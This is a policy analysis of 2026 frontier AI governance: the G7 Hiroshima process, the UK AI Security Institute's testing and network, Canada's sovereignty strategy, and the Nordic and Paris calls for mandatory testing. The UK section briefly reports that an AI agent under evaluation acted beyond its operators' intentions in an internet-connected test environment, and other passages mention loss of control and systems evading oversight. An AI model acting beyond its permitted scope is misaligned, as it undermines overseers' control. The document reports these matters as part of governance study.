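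None of this appears in the growth statement, so the evidence for American consent is mostly Macron's account and the reports of people who were there. President Trump called it "a great meeting". POLITICO's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) reports that participants found common ground in their fear of China. Macron presented standards as a way to keep frontier models from authoritarian governments. That probably made the idea easier for Washington to accept, since it turned a safety proposal into a plan for staying ahead of a rival.

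Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, was more wary. He told POLITICO that American companies tend to offer to set standards at home and then export them, and that a company that owns the standards can make itself unassailable abroad. This is a serious problem for Japan's approach. A voluntary code keeps the United States involved, but if American companies write the technical detail, other governments may end up coordinating around what those companies already do.

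The follow-up was slower and vaguer than Macron had suggested. In September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, told G7 counterparts about a board that would evaluate models before release, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Digital ministers met online on 20 October, with the United States taking part. France then issued a chair's statement, which is the host's account of a discussion and needs no signatures.

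| Text | Issued by | Content on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Kananaskis, June 2025 | All G7 leaders | Adoption, small firms, energy and poorer countries |
| Paris, May 2026 | All G7 digital ministers | Misuse for cyberattacks and dangerous materials; praise for the Hiroshima reports |
| Evian, June 2026 | All G7 leaders | One paragraph on frontier models, asking officials to discuss them and share information |
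| Online, October 2026 | France, as chair | Loss of control, measures before release, and a possible high-level group |

The October statement has the strongest language of the four. It covers unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control, and measures that developers might take at every stage, including before release. It also calls for a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents. It presents a high-level group to connect the G7's digital, cybersecurity, finance and foreign policy officials only as an option. According to 春夏冬, the statement attributes to the French presidency alone the view that the risks are inherently global. At least one other member may not have wanted to endorse that view.

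### The price of wide agreement

The main objection to Japan's approach is that governments secured this agreement by keeping the duties weak. After three years, a frontier developer can still ignore the Hiroshima code, decline to report, or file a vague report, with no consequence except perhaps some damage to its reputation.

Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) makes a related criticism of the G7, that keeping the United States involved lets its likely objections decide what everyone else discusses. France kept broad digital governance off the agenda because the United States would not engage with it, and the summit did not address the need for stronger public controls on AI. According to the paper, France could instead have published some declarations with the other members and partner countries, without asking Washington to sign.

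Japan's first argument in reply is speed. Hisayuki Fujii, the minister who attended in October, said the Hiroshima Process must respond quickly to new risks, and the OECD released a second version of its questionnaire, which covers AI agents, 15 months after the first. A treaty would have taken much longer. Japan also offers to work with other G7 members and the OECD on risk assessment and information sharing, and to spread the G7's approach through the Friends Group. According to *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (2026), the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' summary of the Evian lunch, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi acknowledged the "serious risks" of frontier AI and said Japan hoped to host an AI summit.

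Japan also has some national interest in building on existing work. 春夏冬 points out that a new international institution would start a contest over who designs and leads it, while building on existing work lets Japan bring a process it already runs. Japan has also joined Pax Silica, and in November 2026 it signed the Paris Call, another voluntary pledge.

The reply is convincing about the United States staying involved. The US government has praised the Hiroshima framework under a president who dislikes most international AI texts, and American companies supplied seven of the first 24 reports. The reply is less convincing about whether the framework changes what developers do. The White House Accord of September 2026 asks six American companies to hire outside auditors, which the Hiroshima questionnaire has never required. The incidents of that summer seem to have led to this request within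 months, which the Hiroshima Process had not done in three years.

The Accord could make Japan's framework more useful. The six companies can update their Hiroshima reports every year. If the OECD asked them to publish who audited them and what the auditor found, governments could read the answers in one place without any country having to change its law.

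## The United Kingdom: government testing and common measurement

British ministers want their own experts to test the most capable models so that the government doesn't have to take developers' reports on trust. They think a government that can't measure a risk will write poor rules about it and won't notice when a company breaks them. They also think scientists from different countries can keep working together while their governments argue about treaties. Their main tool for both testing and scientific cooperation is the AI Security Institute, a government research body with over a hundred technical experts. It has no legal power over any developer.

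In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), used the history of factory regulation to argue that a government needs expert institutions as well as laws. In Narayan's account, Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created an inspectorate, at first with only four people for thousands of mills. But the example also supports Narayan's critics, because the 1833 Act let inspectors enter a mill without the owner's consent, while the institute has no such right at a laboratory.

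### The institute and its access to models

Rishi Sunak's government launched the institute at the Bletchley summit in 2023. It grew out of a taskforce set up earlier that year with £100 million. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) gives it three jobs: to understand what the most advanced systems can do, help developers make models more secure before release, and give ministers independent evidence.

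The AI Security Institute was originally called the AI Safety Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, changed the name in February 2025, three days after Britain declined to sign the Paris statement. Kyle said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. The new name pleased people who wanted Britain closer to Washington. The research changed less than it might seem, because the institute was already testing for dangerous abilities and still studies loss of control.

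The latest Budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, according to *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The announcement gives no separate figure for the institute.

The institute gets access to models by agreement with developers. At Bletchley, leading developers accepted the idea of government testing before release, and the institute has negotiated with them since. A company can refuse access or hand over a model too late for thorough tests. The institute can't make a company delay a release, fix a weakness or disclose an incident.

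Even so, the institute often gets early access to models. In April 2026 it was among the few bodies outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company had not released it to the public. In October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". That wording suggests British access may depend partly on American officials as well as American companies. This would not be surprising, since Washington had used export controls on two models four months earlier.

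### What a government test adds

The institute's best recent example is a measurement of hacking ability. Narayan told Parliament that tests published in May 2026 showed the length of hacking tasks leading models could manage had doubled every five months from late 2024. Length in tests like this usually means how long a human expert would need. At that rate, if leading models could manage one-hour tasks in November 2024, their successors would manage 12-hour tasks by May 2026. The newest models were well above the trend.

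A company's report can't easily show this. Each developer tests its own models, often with its own tasks, and may change those tasks from one model to the next. The institute has no product to sell and can run the same tests on rival companies' models over several years.

The Mythos case shows why the last point matters. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and outsiders could reasonably wonder how much of this was marketing. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) notes that the institute tested Mythos in simulated cyberattacks and published its evaluation in April. Governments without access to the model could therefore at least read an assessment by someone other than its maker. The results may not carry over to real targets, which may have defenders who notice the attack and respond.

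Testing also carries risks. Over the summer of 2026, an AI agent at the institute acted beyond what its operators intended, in a test environment that had been deliberately given internet access. The institute stopped the relevant work, investigated and published what it found. It is now tightening limits on internet access and monitoring evaluations in real time. The incident was embarrassing for a government that tells companies to contain their models. But ministers want developers to publish such findings, and their case would be weaker if the institute had kept quiet.

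### A network of testers

Britain wants other governments to measure AI systems in compatible ways. The main group for this began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. China is not a member. The AI Security Institute lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Members have learned at least as much about testing as about the models from the network's joint tests. In the first, in late 2024, British, American and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the results. A second exercise tested two models in ten languages and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. In 2025 members also tested AI agents, with Singapore leading the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and Britain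 leading on cybersecurity. These tests showed that the number of attempts an agent gets can make a big difference to its score.

Governments need these results before they can recognise each other's tests. The National Physical Laboratory's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* describes a new British centre that will work on the science behind such tests and help industry apply them.

In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. In its announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the government attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, noted that the British and American institutes had also already removed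 "safety" from their names.

The most likely reason for the new name was to keep the United States involved, since an administration that rejects global governance can still accept measurement, but nobody has published an account of the discussions. The United States was still on the institute's list of members in 2026, when the network met in Seoul alongside a large machine learning conference. But Chatham House describes the country as a member "on paper" and notes that the network was not designed for political action. American membership therefore doesn't show that the US government would act on a worrying British test result.

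### Agreements with Washington

Britain has also made direct agreements with the United States. In April 2024 the two governments signed a memorandum on testing advanced models together. Later that year their institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before those models came out.

A broader agreement, the Technology Prosperity Deal, followed during President Trump's state visit in September 2025. It covers AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy, and promises continued cooperation between the two testing bodies. It isn't legally binding, and in December 2025 the United States suspended work on it over trade disputes.

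The technical relationship seems to have survived that quarrel, since the British institute had access to Mythos four months later and was working with the US government in October. This is decent evidence for the British view that scientists can cooperate through political disagreements, but it is a fairly mild test because the quarrel was about trade, not AI. Britain has never imposed a rule that cost an American frontier developer much, so nobody knows whether the cooperation would survive one.

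### The bill that keeps moving

The governing Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation" of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. That July, the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for Parliament, said ministers would seek to establish appropriate legislation, but it did not name a bill.

In November 2024 Kyle said a law would come within the next year and would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. By February 2025 the Guardian was reporting a delay, partly because ministers wanted to stay in line with the Trump administration. In June 2025 the government widened the planned bill to also cover copyright and postponed it until at least the next session of Parliament.

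That session has started, but there is still no frontier AI bill. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that common international principles should come before further national law. The government has no timetable for a bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

The EU follows the reverse order, with democratic law first and alignment afterwards. The British order has one advantage, which is that a law written after an agreement is less likely to conflict with other countries' laws. But it also lets the slowest important country delay British legislation, and Parliament could wait for years if the United States refuses to agree to anything.

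Ministers are relying on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It covers essential services such as health, energy and water, and adds data centres and companies that run other organisations' IT. They will have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Officials are also considering how to identify and report near misses involving AI, and whether to cover the risk that autonomous systems evade human oversight. These measures are useful, but the bill would mainly make potential victims harder to attack. Burnham acknowledged that it does not deal with all the problems AI raises.

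Some in Parliament want much more. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the law "patchy and confused" and found that no single body coordinates AI regulation. The government replied on 20 November, stressing the role of existing regulators. Over 70 MPs and peers also asked Burnham to support the MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence. The government said this was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

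### Burnham's four guardrails

Burnham now leads on AI policy and will chair a new Cabinet committee on it. Narayan attends Cabinet as AI minister and works with Lisa Nandy, a secretary of state, on social harms such as sexual images made without consent.

In September Burnham told the UN General Assembly that AI would be central to Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. According to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026), the aim was a common set of global principles and standards. The following day Foreign Secretary Miliband told the Security Council that countries would get AI's full benefits only with regulation in place. Shang and Tan (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, report that at the same meeting Michael Kratsios said rapid progress was no reason to pause.

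Burnham became more specific on 30 November, after receiving a letter from the institute's directors. They wrote that companies were already using AI to build their next models. They believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham responded with four guardrails for what he hopes will become a "Manchester Compact":

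1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. Burnham said these experts might work inside the laboratories.
4. AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

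The institute is to publish details of possible standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency from the United States. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to developers. He wants G20 members to agree to the compact at their summit in November 2027.

The British government is trying to stay close to the United States while asking for something it has resisted. Burnham borrowed Trump's word "guardrails", and the third of his guardrails resembles the outside audits that six companies promised under the White House Accord. The plan does not propose a world regulator, the idea American officials dislike most. The Trump administration could therefore accept a voluntary compact on these lines, but it would be much harder to persuade it to accept a binding one.

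Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. The G20 includes both, which is a good reason to choose it. But it works by consensus, and the New Delhi summit showed that a text both countries accept may contain little. Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) adds that the government was struggling to agree on how far its own rules should go.

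The date of the G20 leaders' meeting is also a problem, because models will handle hacking tasks about five times longer by then if their ability keeps growing at the rate the institute measured. Burnham conceded that governments might need to start putting safeguards in place before the meeting.

### Testing on companies' terms

The main criticism of the British approach is that it works only while companies cooperate. A developer that expects a good result has every reason to hand over its model, while one that is worried about the result can refuse, and that is the model a government most needs to test. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British protection, including these four:

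| Gap | What Britain has in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Legal power to get access to a model | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| Independent checks on safety claims | The institute's tests, and an offer of more help |
| Mandatory incident reporting | A bill covering attacks on essential services; near misses under study |
| Power to stop a dangerous model | Ministers' appeals to companies not to release it |

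The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, gave Burnham an example, complaining that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Anthropic may have had good security reasons, but the public can't judge them without seeing the evidence, and an evaluator that needs a company's permission to publish isn't fully independent.

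Ministers can reply that Britain has gained a lot from cooperation. It had access to Mythos by April, while the EU, which has a binding law, announced an offer of access only around the end of May. The comparison is slightly unfair to the EU, because its power to demand models did not begin until August. Burnham also said that people in the laboratories had told the government that intervention was needed, and a company that wants rules may accept testing without a legal order. A law is also not much use to a regulator that doesn't understand the models, which was Narayan's point about the factories.

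This argument supports having the institute, but it is a weak reason to deny it legal powers, because inspectors can have both expertise and a legal right of entry. Narayan has conceded part of this. In September, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that Narayan thought testing was not enough, though the minister's proposed remedy was stronger national defences.

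A better reason for caution is that Britain might lose access to models if it demanded too much of AI companies. An American company could keep a new model out of the British market, and the institute would then learn less about it than it would under the current agreements. The threat is less credible from Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and can't leave as easily. A law that only turned the existing testing agreements into duties, as Kyle proposed in 2024, would mostly affect companies that don't already cooperate.

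## Canada: national capacity and coalitions of middle powers

Canada, like Britain, wants international rules for frontier AI but has no law for frontier models. British ministers hope to gain influence through testing, while Canadian ministers talk more about dependence. The Canadians think a middle power should build its own computing power and companies, so that it is freer to disagree with Washington, and then work with whichever countries agree with it on a particular issue.

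### What Carney said at Davos

Prime Minister Mark Carney told the World Economic Forum on 20 January 2026 that great powers had begun using tariffs, finance and supply chains as weapons, and that the old rules no longer protected countries like Canada (Carney 2026, *Davos 2026*). He argued that a country bargaining alone with a much stronger one has to accept whatever terms it can get and competes with other countries to be the most accommodating, which he called "the performance of sovereignty while accepting subordination".

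Carney thought that the world would be poorer if each country tried to make everything it needs at home, and that countries could protect themselves more cheaply by sharing the cost. Canada would therefore pursue "variable geometry", meaning different coalitions for different issues. It would also build its strength at home, because "countries earn the right to principled stands by reducing their vulnerability to retaliation".

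Carney mentioned AI only twice in the speech. He listed it among several sectors in which the government was speeding up a trillion dollars of investment. He also said Canada was working on AI with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose "between hegemons and hyper-scalers" (hyper-scalers are the companies that run the largest data centres). Both remarks are about investment and dependence, and the speech contains nothing on testing models or on severe risks.

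Others have built a lot on that one sentence. Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*, which accompanies a November 2026 interview with David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the UN, treats the speech as the basis of a new approach to AI. In The Canadian Press' *Ambassador says Carney's Davos speech is being put into practice at UN* (2026), Lametti said the approach was already taking shape at the UN. This is a little surprising because Carney had listed the UN among the institutions under threat, though he had also said that some coalitions would include the vast majority of nations. The Canadian Press' *UN ambassador Lametti* (2026) reports that Lametti believes the UN has a responsibility for AI governance.

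Some readers doubted the label "middle power". Kirton (2026), in *Carney’s Canada Is a Principal Power in a G7-Centred World*, argued that Canada under Carney looked more like a major power. That may be true of energy and minerals, but it is hard to defend for frontier AI. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others did much of the research behind modern AI at Canadian universities, but American companies then bought Canadian start-ups, hired the researchers and made most of the money.

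### The bill that lapsed

Canada first tried to pass a comprehensive law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which the government introduced in 2022. It would have put duties on companies responsible for "high-impact" systems, but it left the definition of that term to later regulations. Lametti, then justice minister, now describes the bill as "edging more towards the European model".

ChatGPT came out a few months later. In late 2023 the government proposed amendments to bring general-purpose systems into the bill, so it might eventually have covered frontier models. Critics found it vague, and Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, noted complaints that the government had hardly consulted the public. The bill died in January 2025 when Parliament was prorogued, which ends a session and cancels unfinished government bills.

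Parliament never voted the bill down, and Carney's government, which took office two months later, could have revived it but chose a different approach. The Council on Foreign Relations divides that approach into three tracks: building national capacity, passing laws against specific harms and forming coalitions on particular issues. The bill's history shows how hard it is to write one law for a technology that keeps changing. The EU had the same problem with its AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021 and to which lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. The Canadian bill's failure is therefore stronger evidence that the bill was thin and Parliament was slow than that comprehensive laws cannot work.

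Dropping the bill had a drawback for business too. TCIS (2025), a Canadian internet policy group, told the government that companies were reluctant to make major AI investments without clear rules. It added that privacy and consumer laws are hard to apply to AI. This is an advocacy group's account of what companies think, but it contradicts the usual assumption that investors prefer no law.

### What binds a frontier developer in Canada

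As of December 2026, no Canadian statute deals specifically with frontier models. Developers must obey the same privacy, consumer protection and criminal laws as other companies. Canada published a voluntary code of conduct for advanced generative AI in September 2023.

The Toronto company in the earlier example had to notify the European Commission, evaluate its model and report the break-in at the hospital because it sold access in Europe. If it sold only to Canadians, no AI law would require any of this. Cohere, a real Toronto developer, has signed the EU's Code of Practice and so has made promises to a European regulator that have no equivalent in Canadian law.

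Evan Solomon, Canada's first AI minister, prefers narrower laws. When Carney presented the new AI strategy in June 2026, he promised legislation to protect data and privacy (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026), and the strategy also includes consumer protection. In September Solomon went further and affirmed that Canada will have a tech super-regulator "with teeth" (Nichols, 2026). A strong regulator could matter a great deal for frontier developers if Parliament gave it the power to examine their models. A privacy law would not provide that power. It can stop a company from misusing personal data, but it would do little about a model that helps someone attack a power station.

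### AI for All and the stake in Cohere

Carney released the strategy, *AI for All*, on 4 June 2026. The government wants to protect Canadians from harm, get more people and firms to use AI, build infrastructure under Canadian control and help domestic companies grow. *Canada bids to lead middle powers in AI sovereignty race* (Djuric, 2026) reports that the government promised to treat AI as critical infrastructure on a par with energy and defence. The Star's *Wary of Americans, Canada bets on its own AI* (2026) gives a target of 250,000 AI jobs in five years, along with free training and a public supercomputer. Eight days after the release, the American export controls took two Anthropic models offline, which strengthened the case for Canadian infrastructure.

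The international part of the strategy proposes that democracies pool research, talent, computing power and government purchasing, so that they have an alternative to the dominant companies. *Canada's AI Strategy Is Missing a Foreign Policy*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, supported the idea but argued that the government had not worked out how to carry it out. It called on Ottawa to pursue shared computing infrastructure and common standards for trustworthy AI, and to name the forums it meant to lead. Other critics complained that much of the strategy was voluntary and that nobody was in charge of coordinating national security across its six parts.

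The largest commitment to a Canadian developer came on 29 October, when Carney spoke about AI sovereignty at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. McLauchlan (2026), in *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*, reported that the government was investing up to C$1.6 billion for a stake in Cohere. Cohere is in effect acquiring Aleph Alpha, Germany's best-known AI company, so Canada is also buying into a partnership with Germany. The stake is awkward for the government because it would own part of a company that its promised super-regulator may have to discipline.

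Progress on the supercomputer has been slower. The program has C$890 million. In September Solomon suggested that the government would choose a lead organisation in the autumn, but by the end of October he was giving the date as "early in the new year".

These are large sums for Canada but small for the industry. Meta has committed C$13 billion to a single data centre in Alberta, more than six times the C$2 billion the federal government had committed to computing power. Lametti called this gap "the real digital divide", because it separates a handful of companies from every government, including the American one. He also said Canada does not want to rely on hyperscalers "south of the border". Canadian-owned computing power is harder for a foreign government to cut off, but it is likely to cost more than renting from an American company, and money spent on it can't go towards helping Canadian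 firms use AI.

Canada therefore can't buy complete independence, and few people claim it can. Lowey (2026), in *Fully sovereign AI is not possible for Canada*, reports that Sean Mullin and Jaxson Khan of the University of Toronto consider full AI sovereignty out of reach because the supply chain is global. They think the country can still protect its most sensitive data and avoid being coerced. Policy Options suggests judging the spending by whether a hospital or tax agency could keep running if a foreign supplier raised its prices or an export restriction cut off its access. An expensive cluster that no public service uses would fail that test.

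### What the Canada–EU summit agreed

Canada had been gathering partners since before Davos. In February 2026, it launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance with Germany (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). In March, the *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (Government of Canada, 2026) raised the possibility of working together on frontier models with safety as a basic design principle, and Canada agreed on a similar text with Finland in April. The ministers only "committed to explore" this work, so it may never produce a model.

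The summit with the EU in Montreal on 29 and 30 October was the most ambitious of these efforts. The two sides launched an "Alliance for the Future", and Canada is to become the EU's first associate member, though they have yet to define that status, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026). On AI, the results ranged from a signed membership to plans not yet carried out.

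| Item | Status after the summit |
|---|---|
| Canadian membership of Europe's shared supercomputing program | Canada has joined |
| Digital trade agreement | Negotiations finished; not yet in force |
| Joint AI infrastructure and cloud services | Proposed |
| Mutual recognition of AI safety assessments | A commitment to work towards it |

Canadian researchers and businesses can now apply to use JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany. It is part of a European network of 14 supercomputers and 19 "AI factories", which Solomon said offers computing power "no one can build alone". This access is useful for research and smaller companies, but it falls well short of the frontier models that Uppsala University wants mid-sized economies to build together.

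Mutual recognition, which would spare developers repeated tests, matters more for frontier rules. *Europe and Canada Plot a Digital Alliance as US Ties Fray* (Scott, 2026) lists only three technology items that had moved past the proposal stage, and mutual recognition is not among them. The EU requires safety assessments of the most capable models and Canada does not, so Canada could accept assessments made under EU law but would have few of its own to offer in return. Canada would need either a law or a well-equipped testing body to make the arrangement work both ways.

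The summit at least put safety on the agenda, whereas Canada's G7 summit at Kananaskis in 2025 had mostly dealt with AI adoption. In the *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership* (Government of Canada, 2025) that December, Canada and the EU likewise promised to work together on getting AI into hospitals, factories and small firms. Safety assessments were harder to take on, and officials in Montreal were also considering a regulatory body for AI, according to McLauchlan.

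### The Canadian AI Safety Institute

Canada has a body that could carry out some of this testing, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which the government launched in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The institute pays for research on AI risks through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, and directs other projects through the National Research Council. It also takes part in the network of testing bodies that Britain coordinates.

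Canada's institute is closer to a research funder than an inspector. No Canadian law entitles it to see a company's model, and the government may invest up to about 30 times the institute's founding budget in Cohere. Britain has spent far more on its institute, which gets early access to some American models. Canada can benefit from this by cooperating with Britain, and the two countries renewed a partnership on 13 October, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). But Britain's agreements with developers may limit what it can share.

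### Asking for rules abroad without a law at home

Canada now wants international AI rules that go further than any it has imposed at home. It signed the September 2026 call for mandatory testing and the Paris Call in November, and Carney and Solomon are promoting a global "technology stability board" to evaluate models before release. On 3 December, Solomon said the board had to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

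Carney's model for an AI board is the Financial Stability Board, BNN Bloomberg reported. The G20 created that body in 2009 after the financial crisis, and Carney chaired it for seven years. It brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators, which agree on standards and then apply them at home. It can't force countries to comply, but it reviews their progress and publishes the results. This might appeal to governments that don't want a world regulator, but it works for banks because each member country already has a bank regulator with legal powers. Nobody in Ottawa could currently order developers to fix a dangerous AI model before release, even if an international board agreed that they must.

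Canada's order of priorities has a good defence. The country has about 41 million people, less than a tenth of the EU's population, and the developers that worry it most are in California. Canada, like Britain, might lose access to their models if it passed a strict law, and the law would change little about how they build them. An international rule would apply to them wherever they are. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, also praises Canada's approach as based on the rule of law. It argues that the greatest risks will eventually need a treaty, and that more countries should copy Canada until one is possible. That praise is hard to justify when Canada has no statute for frontier models, although the promised laws could make it more deserved.

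The defence is weaker on credibility. At Davos, Carney said that middle powers should be "building what we claim to believe in". A government that believes in mandatory testing could require it at home. This would add little burden if Canada accepted tests that companies already do for the EU, and it would give Canada something to offer Brussels under mutual recognition.

Economic ties to the United States probably explain some of the caution. Americans bought about three-quarters of Canada's goods exports in 2024, and roughly 80% of Canada's internet traffic passes through the United States. In 2025 Canada withdrew a tax on digital services, which fell mostly on American technology companies, to help trade talks with Washington. That is the closest precedent for whether Canada will keep a rule that American companies dislike. The two countries were still in a trade war in November 2026.

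Policy Options similarly criticizes Ottawa for signing agreements with American technology companies while warning about dependence on them. Solomon's answer, quoted in Koetsier's *Canada Declares Digital Independence, But ‘Sovereignty Is Not Solitude’*, is that "we are going to do business with the United States". That is realistic, and Carney never promised to stop. But by Carney's own reasoning, a country has to reduce its exposure to retaliation before it can take a principled stand, and Canada is still in the early stages of reducing its own. A supercomputer and a stake in Cohere cost American developers almost nothing, but a super-regulator with real power over their models would impose costs on them, and Washington could object to it as it did to the tax.

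## The 2026 calls for mandatory testing and an international institution

The two most demanding texts on frontier AI that middle-power leaders produced in 2026 were the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models and the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Norway and Finland launched the first on 21 September, and the second came out of a meeting France hosted on 9 November. Five countries, including Canada, signed both. Neither text is binding. The September call demands more, but mostly of parties other than its signatories, and no company signed it. The Paris Call does not use the word "mandatory", and its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

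### What the September call asks for

The text published by the President of Finland is fewer than 300 words long before the signatures. In it, leaders make one request to companies, one to governments and one to the members of the United Nations.

The leaders want companies to write transparent safety protocols that include mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation, with "sufficient access" for qualified evaluators. They did not specify what kind of access is sufficient, though the value of a test depends heavily on it. An evaluator who can only type questions into the finished product will mostly get refusals. With a version that has no safeguards, the evaluator can measure what the model can do, and therefore what a criminal could do with it after getting past the safeguards.

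"Mandatory" is also ambiguous. The leaders wanted companies to put mandatory testing in their own protocols, and did not ask any parliament to require it by law. On a narrow reading, a company could comply by making tests compulsory under its own policy, as the Seoul commitments already ask. The sponsors probably wanted more. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026) reports that Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, said the same day that AI needs stronger regulation.

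The second request is for governments and regional organisations, such as the EU, to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. This access may be part of the appeal for Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan, which all signed and have no frontier developer of their own to question.

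The third request is the most ambitious. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" with three functions:

1. It would set standards, so that governments have a common idea of what a safe model is.
2. It would "enable verification". This could mean inspectors who visit laboratories, or only an agreed method for checking whether developers ran the tests they reported.
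3. It would convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

Suppose governments had agreed that a model crosses a threshold when it can break into a power company's network without human help, and a testing institute finds that a new model can do this. The institution would then convene governments to decide what to do, but the leaders' call would not give it the power to stop the release. The leaders also did not say who would set the thresholds or measure the models. This is a large gap because ministers never produced the thresholds they planned in Seoul.

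A Norwegian news agency's summary, which Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen reprinted, changed the meaning of the third function so that the institution would summon states that cross the limits. This would make it something like a disciplinary body for governments, which the United States would find even harder to accept than a meeting place.

### Why Norway and Finland launched it

The call came after a summer of incidents at American laboratories and two days before the Security Council met on AI. The President of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) says the call aims to keep the most advanced models under humanity's control.

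Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said that controlling the security risk takes political action and clear expectations that technology companies will take responsibility. He also wanted the most advanced models to develop at a pace that lets people stay in control. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, expects AI to matter more than any other technology in human history. He saw a choice between competing, cooperating and slowing down, and preferred to cooperate.

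The political leaders' call does not include a slowdown in AI development, but Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen note that the heads of several large AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, had recently argued for one, with full support from OpenAI's Sam Altman.

A Norwegian radio interviewer asked the minister, Micaelsen, what an appeal would change. Micaelsen more or less conceded that it might change little, but said Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political tool it has, because a few companies in a few countries lead the research. Norway is also outside the EU and has no vote on the AI Act, so a wider agreement would give it a say that it lacks in the EU, although the ministers did not make that argument.

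In a speech published as *Expectations for the Hiroshima AI Process*, a Norwegian government representative argued that a rich country where people trust each other and do nearly everything online is an attractive target for criminals using AI. The speaker acknowledged that differing national requirements burden global platforms, but said Norway could not deal with AI-enabled fraud alone. The same reasoning supports common standards for both fraud and models that escape their testing environments.

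### France's own route

France did not sign the September call, as Le Monde Informatique pointed out at the time in *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. The French government seems not to have explained why.

One plausible reason is that an institution open to every UN member could have become a rival to the platform for democracies that President Emmanuel Macron had announced at Evian in June. Another is that France is home to Mistral, while Norway and Finland have no comparable developer to protect. Dislike of mandatory rules is a poor explanation by itself, because the EU's AI Act already requires evaluation in France.

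The French position has always included building an AI industry as well as regulating it. On 3 December, less than a month after the Paris Call, Macron urged Europe to invest faster in AI to keep up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026). Mistral's signature on the Paris Call suits both aims, since it lets France show that its leading developer accepts the commitments France asks of American developers.

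The Paris meeting may have started as a smaller event. Three days beforehand, Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) described it as a gathering of practitioners, researchers and industrialists. About 50 people, including heads of government, eventually took part in Paris and by video. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Altman, Amodei, Microsoft president Brad Smith and US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent among them. Teige reports that Stubb joined by video.

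### What the Paris signatories promised

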